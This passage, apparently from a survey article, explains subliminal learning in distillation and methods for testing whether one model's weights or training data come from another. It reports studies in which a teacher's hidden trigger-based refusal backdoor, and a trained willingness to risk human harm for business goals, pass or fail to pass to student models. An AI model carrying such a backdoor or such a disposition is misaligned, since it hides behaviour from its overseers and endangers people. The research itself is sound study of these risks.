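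The student starts from w and takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. If it minimises the squared difference, its weights change by

s = η JᵀJd

where η sets the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, multiply s by d:

d · s = η |Jd|²

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. Imitating the teacher therefore never moves the student away from it, and moves the student towards it whenever the trait changed the teacher's output. The prompt can be unrelated to the trait. A student that starts from other weights has a different J, and in that case the theorem doesn't guarantee transfer or rule it out.

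Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models that differ in known ways. Most were versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, and two versions could share their starting weights, the order of their pretraining text, both or neither. They trained students on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal and counted how many students favoured that animal more than every control student did.

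| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and text order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design | 14% | 2.5 points |

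Every row shows more transfer than chance would produce, so transfer doesn't require a shared starting point. But a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training so long that it damaged the student's command of language. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its finished text, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Someone who has the teacher's weights can train a student this way, but a customer who only buys answers normally can't.

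Larger models show a similar pattern. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama model on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found much the same pattern for skills. A teacher trained to count letters passed some of that ability to a copy of its own base model through answers to unrelated requests. A Nemotron student, built on a different base, scored 9.5% after training on a teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on a control's. Direct training raised its score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

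If a suspected student shares an arbitrary preference with its teacher, the most likely explanation may be that both were built on the same base model, because distillation between different base models would usually transfer such a preference much more weakly.

### How numbers can carry a preference

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to those activations can change the model's behaviour, for example by making it talk about cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that a student model learns such a vector when it is trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that expresses a love of cats.

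Researchers measured how a system prompt about loving cats shifted the teacher's activations on average. When they removed that shift while the teacher wrote the numbers used to train the student, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they dropped the prompt and added the shift directly to the teacher's activations, the student did acquire it. Training also shifted the student's activations in a closely matching way, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's trait-related behaviour.

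The vector makes the teacher favour cats and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that is a copy of the same model can reproduce this change by learning the same vector, which also makes the student favour cats. In another model, the vector for cats has different side effects on numbers. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo with its own trait vectors, OLMo became worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences.

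This account also explains why some traits fail to transfer even between copies. System prompts about raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs produced vectors that didn't change Qwen's stated preferences, and students didn't acquire those preferences from the numbers either. But the account may be incomplete, because Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%, so models seem to differ in how much of the signal lies in the choice of numbers and how much in their arrangement.

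A student can also pick up a blurred version of its teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how training on their outputs changed the student's probability for all 30. A teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's probability for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56% of tests a closely related answer did. The teacher's own answer came first in about 25% of tests, compared with the roughly 3% expected by chance with 30 candidates.

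All of Zhao and Zhong's students started from the same model as their teachers. Even in that favourable case, an investigator who looked only for exact matches between their preferences would often miss the connection. She should also check whether the student's unusual preferences are similar to the teacher's.

### Values in ordinary answers

Companies usually distil a model by collecting its worked solutions and explanations, rather than random numbers. Researchers have begun to test whether this material carries the teacher's values to a student with a different base model.

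Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained Llama models as teachers, each on the majority survey answers of one social group, such as Democrats or Republicans. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering pronoun puzzles, general knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo students on these answers, none of which dealt with the survey's subjects. Teachers trained on opposing groups differed by 62.8 percentage points in how strongly they sided with one group. Their students differed by an average of 3.6 points for Llama, 1.5 for Qwen and 5.6 for OLMo.

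The students therefore inherited between 2% and 9% of the difference between their teachers, and even this may overstate how much opinion passed. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the models' apparent leaning usually reversed too, which suggests that training had partly taught them to favour high- or low-numbered options. Some of what the students inherited could be that habit. Training the students on free-form mathematics doesn't rule this out, because the researchers still measured their opinions with numbered options.

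Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found a much larger effect. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one to accept a risk of human harm for the sake of a business goal and one to avoid that risk. In test scenarios, the first avoided harm 25% of the time and the second 56%. Both models then wrote step-by-step answers to science and engineering questions. The researchers kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, so that differences in accuracy couldn't lead the students to learn different values.

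One student, Qwen2.5-7B, avoided harm in 31% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 59% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. The figures for Granite, a student from a different company (IBM), were 28% and 52%. Both students reproduced most of the 31-point difference between the teachers, even though they were trained only on technical questions.

Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to about 2% of the tokens in the answers, where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. These were often ordinary words such as "rather" and "how". Leaving those tokens out of training cut the gap between the Qwen students from 28 points to 20 and between the Granite students from 23 to 10. Having another model paraphrase every answer didn't remove the effect. A smaller gap also appeared when the students wrote all the text themselves and the teachers only scored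 it.

The effect was less reliable with teachers built from a Mistral model, whose Granite students were almost indistinguishable. The harm-accepting teachers also did not consistently change how often students complied with plainly harmful requests. A student may therefore adopt a teacher's way of weighing business against safety without adopting its refusal behavior.

It isn't clear why Tang and Yen found so much more transfer than Liu and colleagues. Tang and Yen's students learned from long worked solutions, while two of the three datasets that Liu and colleagues used gave only a single letter or number per question. Tang and Yen also used teachers four times as large and tested a different kind of value. Both studies compared students that differed only in their teacher, which makes a small inherited difference visible. An investigator in a real dispute has one suspected student and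 no matched student to compare it with, so a difference of three points would probably be too small to distinguish from the variation among unrelated models.

Behaviour that only appears in special circumstances seems to pass less easily from teacher to student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers with a backdoor, a hidden rule to refuse any prompt containing a certain trigger. The teachers followed the rule almost perfectly, but students trained on their written answers inherited little of it. Students trained on the teachers' full token probabilities could inherit substantially more. A political taboo is similar if it changes the model's behaviour only when a particular subject comes up.

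### Asking a model who made it

People often cite a model's answer to "who made you?" as evidence of distillation, as when Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes called itself Claude. In July 2026, researchers tested how reliable this evidence is. They collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several well-known assistants, removed every example that mentioned an AI model or company, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. For comparison, they used human-written answers to the same questions.

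Afterwards, they asked each model 22 questions about identity, eight times each. OLMo-3-32B, a base model, called itself Claude in 52.8% of its replies after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 2.8% after training on the human answers. When asked "who do you work for lol", it replied that Anthropic had created it, though that name appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data.

When a model fine-tuned on Claude's answers calls itself Claude, the likely cause is an ordinary association learned in pretraining, though the result resembles subliminal learning. Recent models are pretrained on a great deal of AI-written text and many discussions of AI assistants. ChatGPT, for example, appears 62.8 million times in OLMo-3's pretraining text. From such text, a model can learn what Claude's writing looks like and that its writer calls itself Claude. Fine-tuning on Claude's answers then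 makes the model write in that style, which leads it to use the name as well.

Several details support this explanation. The effect was larger in base models with more recent training text, and Pythia, the oldest, didn't show it. The fine-tuned models tended to name older, much-discussed versions of an assistant rather than the one that supplied the answers. GPT-4o produced a large effect as a teacher, while GPT-5.5, whose style may be further from what the pretraining text associates with ChatGPT, produced little. When the researchers had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English without formatting, the effect almost vanished in two of three models. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 points of a 66-point rise remained, so the content of the answers seems to have mattered there as well.

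A model can also identify itself as another company's assistant without having been fine-tuned on that assistant's answers. OLMo-3-32B called itself GPT in 25.6% of replies before fine-tuning and in 45.5% after fine-tuning on the human answers. Learning to respond like an assistant evidently made it more likely to give the name of the most famous one. A model calling itself GPT is therefore not proof that its developer fine-tuned it on GPT's outputs.

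A model that gives the right name may still have been distilled from another model, because developers can train it to give that name. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) used trick questions about identity to estimate how heavily models had been distilled. Phi-4, a model openly trained on GPT's outputs, didn't get the highest score, perhaps because its developers had curated the data about identity. Models also differ in how well they resist such questions. *STEMMA* (2026) pressed models to misidentify themselves and succeeded between 0% and 82% of the time, depending on the model.

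The July experiment included one test of whether a model that adopts its teacher's name also adopts its values. The researchers used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a finished assistant from Alibaba. It called itself Claude in 4.0% of replies after training on human answers and in 40.3% after training on Sonnet 4's. They then asked it 20 questions about subjects politically sensitive in China, five times each. Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o almost never simply asserted the Chinese government's position. Qwen did so significantly more often, and training on Claude's answers didn't make it answer these questions as Claude does. In all five of its replies about Taiwan, the retrained Qwen called the island an inalienable part of China, while Sonnet 4 called its status "complex and contested".

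So a model can adopt another's manner and name while keeping its own politics. The experiment was exploratory, with few questions and one training run for each combination, and the fine-tuning data were everyday answers that would seldom concern China. A larger dataset, or one that included political questions, might have changed the model's positions too. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's style, stated identity and values as signs of the same thing.

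### Whether censorship passes to a student

The American company CTGT tested the same question in the other direction, by training an American model on a Chinese one's answers. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the students came from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of models with published weights. CTGT has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells small distilled models to companies in regulated industries, and its founder, Cyril Gorlla, told Semafor that such companies hesitate to use anything based on Chinese models, partly because they fear inherited censorship. Semafor also reports that the models CTGT sells don't use Chinese models.

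The company wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a subject sensitive in China with a comparable one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. This separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. Four AI models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with human scores on a sample of 96. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, which Gorlla published under the name cgorlla, reports that DeepSeek's scores for the two halves of a pair differed by 45 points on the main political questions. Every student stayed within one point of the GPT-OSS model it was built from. For example, DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a student trained on its outputs described "internment-type facilities".

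However, the students learned only to solve financial problems, and none of the training data touched on subjects sensitive in China. Readers on the forum Hacker News, where Gorlla posted the results, objected that nobody should expect financial calculations to teach censorship. Gorlla answered that most companies distil models for narrow tasks like this, so the result applies to them. His defence is reasonable, but it makes the finding much narrower than the claim in his post's title.

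The dataset was also small. According to a passage one reader quoted from CTGT's write-up, it had 220 training prompts and a few hundred training examples, whereas Tang and Yen started from more than 16,000 questions. CTGT tested only one pair of model families, which had different starting weights, and didn't establish why the censorship didn't pass to the student. It published its questions and code, so others can repeat the test with a broader dataset or with a Qwen student, which the company says it plans to try next.

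DeepSeek's own distilled models offer a less controlled comparison. Researchers who needed censored models for a separate study passed over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1. They suggested that the uncensored Llama model it was built on might be the reason. But a student can learn censored answers directly if its training data includes them. *R1dacted* (2025) explored this kind of training, including how the method of adding censored examples affects whether the student learns the censorship and extends it to other questions.

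### Why a missing resemblance does not clear a model

An investigator can use these experiments to roughly rank what to look for. A student readily picks up its teacher's style and the opinions its teacher states outright in its answers. A general disposition, such as how much weight to give safety, can transfer through technical answers, but how strongly it does so varies a great deal. Arbitrary preferences transfer reliably between copies of the same model but only weakly between different models. When the training data left out a particular subject, such as Taiwan, students have so far kept their own base model's positions on it.

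A developer could therefore train a model on millions of a rival's coding solutions and still get a model whose value profile is closer to its own base model's than to the rival's. The result may even depend on technical details of the training. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that best explained a set of numbers. They recovered a prompt naming the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts on their main test. In some settings, they recovered the trait from data that had failed to pass it to a student. Some models that had shown no sign of the trait acquired it after changes to the training method, such as adjusting only the part of the model that represents individual tokens.

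Later training can also erase values a student learned from its teacher. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models with strong political leanings again on a nearly even mixture of both groups' answers, which brought them all back to the middle. In Tang and Yen's study, preference training removed less of the teacher's influence. It made the students more cautious overall, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than those taught by the unmodified one.

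Suppose that 30% of distilled students share their teacher's distinctive values, that 5% of unrelated models do so by coincidence, and that an investigator initially thinks distillation is 50% likely. Finding the resemblance should raise her estimate to about 86%. Not finding it should lower her estimate only to about 42%, because 70% of distilled students wouldn't show it either. The real rates are unknown and must vary from case to case. A missing resemblance would be stronger evidence against distillation if she knew that the alleged training data included the teacher's moral and political answers, since a student that had learned from those should show some sign of it.

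## Testing whether one model's weights come from another

If two models share an arbitrary preference, an investigator can test whether they have the same base model without asking either one about its values. The strongest tests compare the models' weights. Others compare their internal activity, and some need only their answers.

Most of these tests can't detect distillation, because a student that learned from a teacher's answers has none of the teacher's weights. So if two models share values but have unrelated weights, the shared values could come from distillation, common data or similar aims, but not from copied weights.

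### Comparing the weights

Pretraining starts from random weights, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to build a statistical test. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that two models' weights are independent, meaning that training began from separate random draws. Only those draws are treated as random, so two models count as independent even if they learned from identical data or one learned from the other's outputs. This means the test is designed not to detect distillation. Two models that different companies fine-tuned from the same base are dependent, so a positive result doesn't show that either company copied the other.

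To reject the null hypothesis, the investigator needs to know how similar two independent models could be by chance. Retraining a model many times to find out would be far too expensive, but there is a shortcut. Each layer of a model contains many hidden units, components that each compute one number, and their order is arbitrary. Swapping unit 5 with unit 90, along with their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged. Standard training methods also treat all units alike, so training was just as likely to produce the shuffled version as the real one. The simplest form of the test has four steps:

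1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of the first model and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat the shuffle until there are 99 shuffled copies.
4. Count the copies that are at least as similar to the second model as the original is. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by 100.

If the models are independent, the original is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 versions. A p-value of 0.01 then occurs exactly 1% of the time, however similar unrelated models usually are. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, unit 5 in the first still corresponds to unit 5 in the second, and shuffling destroys this match.

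With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. A faster version of the test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, checks whether the paired units have the same positions, and combines the results from all layers. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The test found all 69 related pairs, with negligible p-values. One related model, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the original amount. Comparing four unrelated models with Llama 2 gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.88.

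Comparing the models' next-token predictions was less reliable. The predictions of Code Llama, which Meta built from Llama 2, were less similar to Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models were.

Someone who copies a model can defeat the exact test by shuffling the copy's hidden units, which doesn't change its answers. Shuffling can't make an independent model look like a copy, though. To detect shuffled copies, Zhu and colleagues designed a second test, which compares two sets of activations that any such shuffle should rearrange in the same way. It doesn't guarantee exact p-values, but its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, while those for related pairs were close to zero. It also works on models of different sizes. For example, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably reused in the smaller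 Llama 3.2 3B.

Another method looks for traces of a model's random starting weights in its behaviour. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang et al., 2025) found that an untrained model already favours some tokens over others, and that a faint trace of this bias remains after training. The test feeds random inputs to both models, picks out the outputs that both score lowest, and checks whether those scores rise and fall together. The researchers trained small models on the same text in the same order but from different starting weights, and the test linked each model to its own starting weights and not to another model's. The test needs the model's internal activity or its scores for every possible next token, which companies that sell only answers don't normally provide.

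A student with different starting weights from its teacher should therefore look unrelated to it. *SeedPrints* recognised some distilled models, but those also descended from the source model's weights. The method could still help explain a shared quirk by showing whether two models started from the same weights, which makes subliminal learning much stronger.

### A fingerprint based on refusals

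The method in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) is the closest of these to a value fingerprint. It uses the difference between a model's internal responses to harmful and harmless requests.

Xu and Sheng collected about 5,000 requests of each kind. As a model reads a request, they record its activations at the final token in every layer. For each layer, they average the activations over the harmful requests (μ_h) and over the harmless ones (μ_s). The layer's refusal vector is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

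r = (μ_h − μ_s) / |μ_h − μ_s|

They then average these vectors over the middle 90% of layers and scale the result to length 1 again, which gives the fingerprint. The cosine similarity between two fingerprints is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A sample of 500 prompts gave almost the same fingerprint as the full set.

The researchers tested 76 models that other developers had derived from six base families. Each model's fingerprint was most similar to the base fingerprint from its own family. Similarities among eight independently trained models were between −0.02 and 0.03, which left a wide gap between related and unrelated models. The size of the gap depended on how the derived model had been changed.

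| Change to the model | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Adapters (training a small set of added weights) | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merging with another model | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Deliberately breaking the safety training | 0.47 to 0.50 |

The near-zero scores suggest that the fingerprint doesn't measure a model's attitude to harm, despite the method's name. Most assistants refuse many of the same requests, so if the fingerprint measured what models refuse, unrelated assistants should often have similar fingerprints. Their fingerprints differ because the numbers inside a model have no fixed meaning, so the seventh activation in one model has nothing to do with the seventh in another. The cosine similarity between random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models like these, has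 a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The scores for the eight unrelated models varied by roughly that much.

Two companies could therefore separately train assistants to refuse exactly the same requests and still get a similarity near zero. The requests help to locate a direction inside each model, but these directions can be compared only between models with shared weights. The last row of the table shows the reverse case, in which models had lost much of their safety training but the test could still detect their descent. Because of this, a high score is good evidence that two models share ancestry, but not that they share values.

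For the same reason, the fingerprint probably can't identify a distilled model's teacher. Xu and Sheng included one distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned from R1's outputs but started from Llama's weights. They treated it as a descendant of Llama and did not compare it with R1. Its similarity to four other Llama descendants ranged from 0.53 to 0.63. A pruned model, with many of its weights removed, scored only 0.29 to 0.34 against its Llama relatives.

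The main practical obstacle is that an outsider can calculate the fingerprint only if the weights are public or the developer cooperates, because customers who buy a model's answers never see its activations. Xu and Sheng have so far only proposed that developers publish a compressed fingerprint with a cryptographic proof that it came from the real model, or deposit it with a trusted third party. They also did not test whether the method works when someone deliberately trains a copied model to change its refusal vector. Two older methods that also need internal access matched the new method's perfect accuracy on a set of 48 derived models, so accuracy alone is no reason to prefer it.

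### Comparing only the answers

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method that geneticists use to compare populations. They treat each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose 128 unfinished pieces of text, taken from collections of mathematics or computer code.
2. Have each model continue each piece 32 times. Keep only the first four characters, because models divide words into tokens differently.
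3. For every pair of models, calculate how much their continuations overlap, and convert the overlap into a distance.
4. Feed the distances to a standard algorithm that joins close models into a tree.

If P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's continuations of prompt g that begin with a, and P₂(a|g) is the same share for the second model, the similarity and distance are

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

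D = −log S

where each sum runs over all prompts and continuations. Suppose there is one prompt with two continuations. Model A chooses them 80% and 20% of the time, model B 60% and 40%, and model C 10% and 90%. The similarity between A and B is 0.94, giving a distance of 0.06. Between A and C it is only 0.35, giving a distance of about 1.1. The prompts must leave room for disagreement. Almost every model would complete "May the force be with" in the same way, so that prompt would tell an investigator nothing.

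Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. For five descendants of Mistral 7B with known histories, the method recovered the correct tree using the mathematics prompts. Using the code prompts, it recovered the branches but put the root in the wrong place. In the larger set, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear groups, while OPT, Pythia, Falcon and GPT-3 were mixed together. This may be because OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were trained on versions of the same web crawl. If so, closeness in the tree can reflect shared training data as well as shared weights.

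Nikolić and colleagues compare only the next word that each model chooses after short prompts with no obvious continuation. They use unrelated control models as a baseline. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the links they reported were real (precision), and they found 80% to 90% of the real links (recall).

On the larger collection, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. A bigger sample makes smaller similarities detectable, including some that don't come from descent. The controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell below 10%, partly because the collection contained specialised models for subjects such as medicine. Two unrelated medical models can easily look like parent and child if all the controls are general assistants.

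Later methods compare more than the next word. *LLM DNA* (2026) collects each model's full responses to 600 prompts and uses another model to turn every response into numbers that represent its meaning. It then compresses these into one short list per model. A classifier trained on these lists scored a related pair higher than an unrelated pair 98% to 99% of the time, against 79% for one that used *PhyloLM*'s distances. The comparison was fairly small, with 83 documented pairs and 83 random ones, and four-fifths of those were used for training. Random pairs also tend to be easy to recognise as unrelated, because two models picked from 153 organisations will seldom come from the same developer.

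*STEMMA*, a method from mid-2026, tests for unusual mistakes that two models share. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, it selects 40 that the source model confidently answers wrongly whatever the order of the options, excluding questions on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. The investigator puts these 40 questions to the suspect model, with the options in four different orders, and counts how often it gives the source's wrong answer. Choosing the questions requires the source model's next-token scores, but testing the suspect requires only its text answers.

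In one example, the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its base model on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while a separately trained Qwen3 model matched the base model on 10. With 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21. Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. The same selection might work for moral questions, using answers that are rare among unrelated models instead of wrong answers.

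*STEMMA* also retests the method from Nikolić and colleagues, and the result depended heavily on the format of the prompts. When some models received plain text and others received it in the usual chat formatting, a related pair outscored an unrelated one only 55.6% of the time, little better than guessing. When every model received plain text, the figure was 98.8%, slightly higher than the 96.5% for *STEMMA*'s own method. Most commercial assistants accept only chat messages, and their providers may add hidden instructions, so an investigator can't count on every model receiving plain text alone.

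A test based on answers could in principle detect distillation, since the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers. None of these four methods has been shown to identify a teacher whose weights the student doesn't share. *STEMMA*'s benchmark contains distilled models, but it groups each with its base model, so finding the base counts as success. In *LLM DNA*, Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs appeared close to other Qwen models. The base model's influence can evidently remain strong after distillation, and a match with the base doesn't identify the teacher.

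### Where family trees mislead

The tree-building algorithm in *PhyloLM* assumes that common ancestors are extinct, as they usually are in biology. Mistral 7B is an ancestor of OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr, but people still use it, so it appears at the end of a branch like its descendants. A reader could mistake a parent for a sibling. Yax and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at the distances between models rather than treat each fork as a historical event.

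A deeper problem is that a tree can't show when a model has several parents. Developers can merge two models by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them, or train one model on synthetic data from many others. A tree has only one route between any two models, so it might place a merged model beside one parent or somewhere between the two.

Suppose four developers each train a model on two datasets. Model A learns from datasets 1 and 2, B from 2 and 3, C from 3 and 4, and D from 4 and 1. If shared data determines similarity, the models form a ring in which each resembles its two neighbours equally. A tree can pair A with B and C with D, or A with D and B with C, but either way it hides two of the four real connections, and a small amount of measurement noise could decide which two. The documented histories of models such as Olmo 3, with their many upstream models and datasets,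 look more like this ring than like a tree.

One alternative is to report a set of likely ancestors. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, start with a pool of candidates and test whether all are equally similar to the suspect model. If the closest candidate stands out, they move it into the set and repeat the test on the rest until none stands out. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 members.

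Such a set doesn't show how much each ancestor contributed, and it will miss any whose influence is too faint to detect. Qiu and colleagues also tested the method on chains, where one ancestor was the suspect's parent and the other its grandparent. Two parents from unrelated families may be harder to find, because each may have influenced the model less.

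## Testing whether a model was trained on another's outputs

Tests for copied weights can trace a distilled student to its base model but not to its teacher. To identify the teacher, an investigator has to distinguish between what the student learned from the teacher's text and what it had already learned elsewhere.

### Traces in the wording

Some teacher models use distinctive phrases or formatting. Rawat and colleagues looked at 200 answers to mathematics problems from each of several models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used numbered "Step" headings in every answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers. A student model may copy such a phrase, but so may any model whose pretraining text included enough of the teacher's writing.

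Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, looked for less obvious habits. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on answers from one of five teachers and tried to identify which one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Overall similarity between the student's text and each teacher's was almost useless, ranking a true teacher above a false one about 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Checking which teacher gave the student's text the highest probability didn't work reliably either.

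The researchers had more success when they replaced each word with its part of speech. "The old dog barked" and "A new car stopped" have no words in common, but both consist of a determiner, an adjective, a noun and a verb. They took the 50 most common patterns of four parts of speech and trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by how it used these patterns. They compared this with a classifier based on sequences of one to four words.

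| Student's task | Accuracy from word sequences | Accuracy from part-of-speech patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | 56% | 69% |
| Reasoning about relationships (QuaRel) | 50% | 59% |
| Summarising film reviews | 44% | 54% |
| Summarising medical papers (PubMed) | 68% | 71% |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 48% | 51% |
| Summarising news | 58% | 60% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 56% | 55% |

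These figures come from the paper's results table. The main text gives different figures for three of the tasks, such as 67% against 48% for CommonsenseQA, but the same method scores higher on each. The patterns clearly carry some information about the teacher, though not enough to support an accusation. The classifier also has to choose one of the five candidates even if the real teacher isn't among them.

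### Comparing a student with an earlier version

Rawat and colleagues instead measure how well the student predicts each candidate teacher's text, and how much better it does so than a reference model. The reference model is an earlier version of the student, ideally the exact model the developer started from before the suspected distillation.

For a model M and an answer of n tokens, let

ℓ_M = −(1/n) Σ log p_M(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

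where the sum runs over the tokens in the answer. This is the average negative log-likelihood, and a lower value means that the model predicts the text better. If R is the reference and S is the student, a candidate teacher's score is

f = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

Suppose teacher A's text has an ℓ of 1.40 under the reference and 1.10 under the student, while teacher B's has 1.00 and 0.90. The scores are 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, so A is more likely to be the teacher. Training raised the typical probability of a token in A's text by about 35% and in B's by about 11%. An investigator who looked only at the student would pick B, because the student predicts B's text better than A's. But the reference does too, perhaps because B writes plainly.

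The full procedure has four steps:

1. Choose about 200 prompts. They needn't be the ones the developer used.
2. Collect an answer to each prompt from every candidate teacher, and cut long answers to 2,048 tokens so that length doesn't decide the result.
3. Calculate f for every answer.
4. Pick the teacher with the highest average score, or sort each teacher's scores from highest to lowest and pick the one that leads at the most ranks.

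The investigator needs only text from the teachers, but token probabilities from the student and the reference model. She can calculate these probabilities if the weights of those two models are public.

The researchers trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen students, each on about 1,000 answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. They kept the 19 students that had improved at mathematics and tested them with problems from a different dataset. The method identified the right teacher for all 19 from four candidates, including Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of them. Using the student's raw likelihood without the reference identified the right teacher for only two of the seven students taught by Llama and none of the other twelve.

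The signal appeared after only 32 training examples. But those examples were the student's only new training data, while a commercial developer would probably mix a teacher's answers with a lot of other text. The method also worked when the researchers tested the mathematics students with programming prompts. It did less well when the teacher had been given unusual formatting instructions that the detector lacked, identifying the teacher for two of four students, or three of four if the candidates were first given examples of the student's writing.

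The result can depend on which model is used as the reference. For a Llama student taught by GPT-OSS, the method gave the right answer with two different instruction-tuned Llama models as the reference and the wrong answer with two Llama base models. The difference between a base model and a finished assistant includes all the changes from the original developer's post-training, which can hide the effect of a later teacher.

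The researchers also tested seven public models known to have learned from DeepSeek's R1, six of them released by DeepSeek. The method correctly picked R1 as the teacher of all seven from ten candidates, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's o1 and o3. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers used only R1's final answers. Leaving out the reasoning removed most of the text, since R1's answers to one set of problems averaged about 3,580 words with it and 225 without it.

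That is a serious limitation, because some companies show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. The problem may be smaller if the student also trained only on summaries or final answers, since the investigator would then be testing it with the same kind of text. Llama-3.3-70B doesn't produce separate reasoning, and the method recognised it as the teacher every time.

### When the teacher may not be among the candidates

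Picking the most likely teacher is easier than deciding whether any of the candidates taught the student. To decide that, Rawat and colleagues measure the gap between the two highest average scores. They report distillation only if the gap is significantly above a threshold on two sets of prompts and the same candidate scores highest on both. They set the threshold using students whose teachers they know.

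To measure false positives, they removed the real teacher from the list, so the correct result was to name no teacher. They set the threshold in two ways. For a "new student", they used models with other bases, including some that had the same teacher. For a "new teacher", they used only students of other teachers.

| Real teacher | Students detected | False positives, new student | False positives, new teacher |
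|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

The method ranked Llama first for all seven of its students, but the gap was usually too small to count as a detection. The gap was much larger for students of GPT-OSS and Qwen, which write out long reasoning. A threshold that suits one teacher can therefore be too high or too low for another.

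An outside investigator will often face the "new teacher" problem. She can't easily set a threshold for Claude unless she has several student models known to have been trained on Claude's outputs and not on other models' outputs. Anthropic could train such models itself, which gives it an advantage over anyone trying to check its claims.

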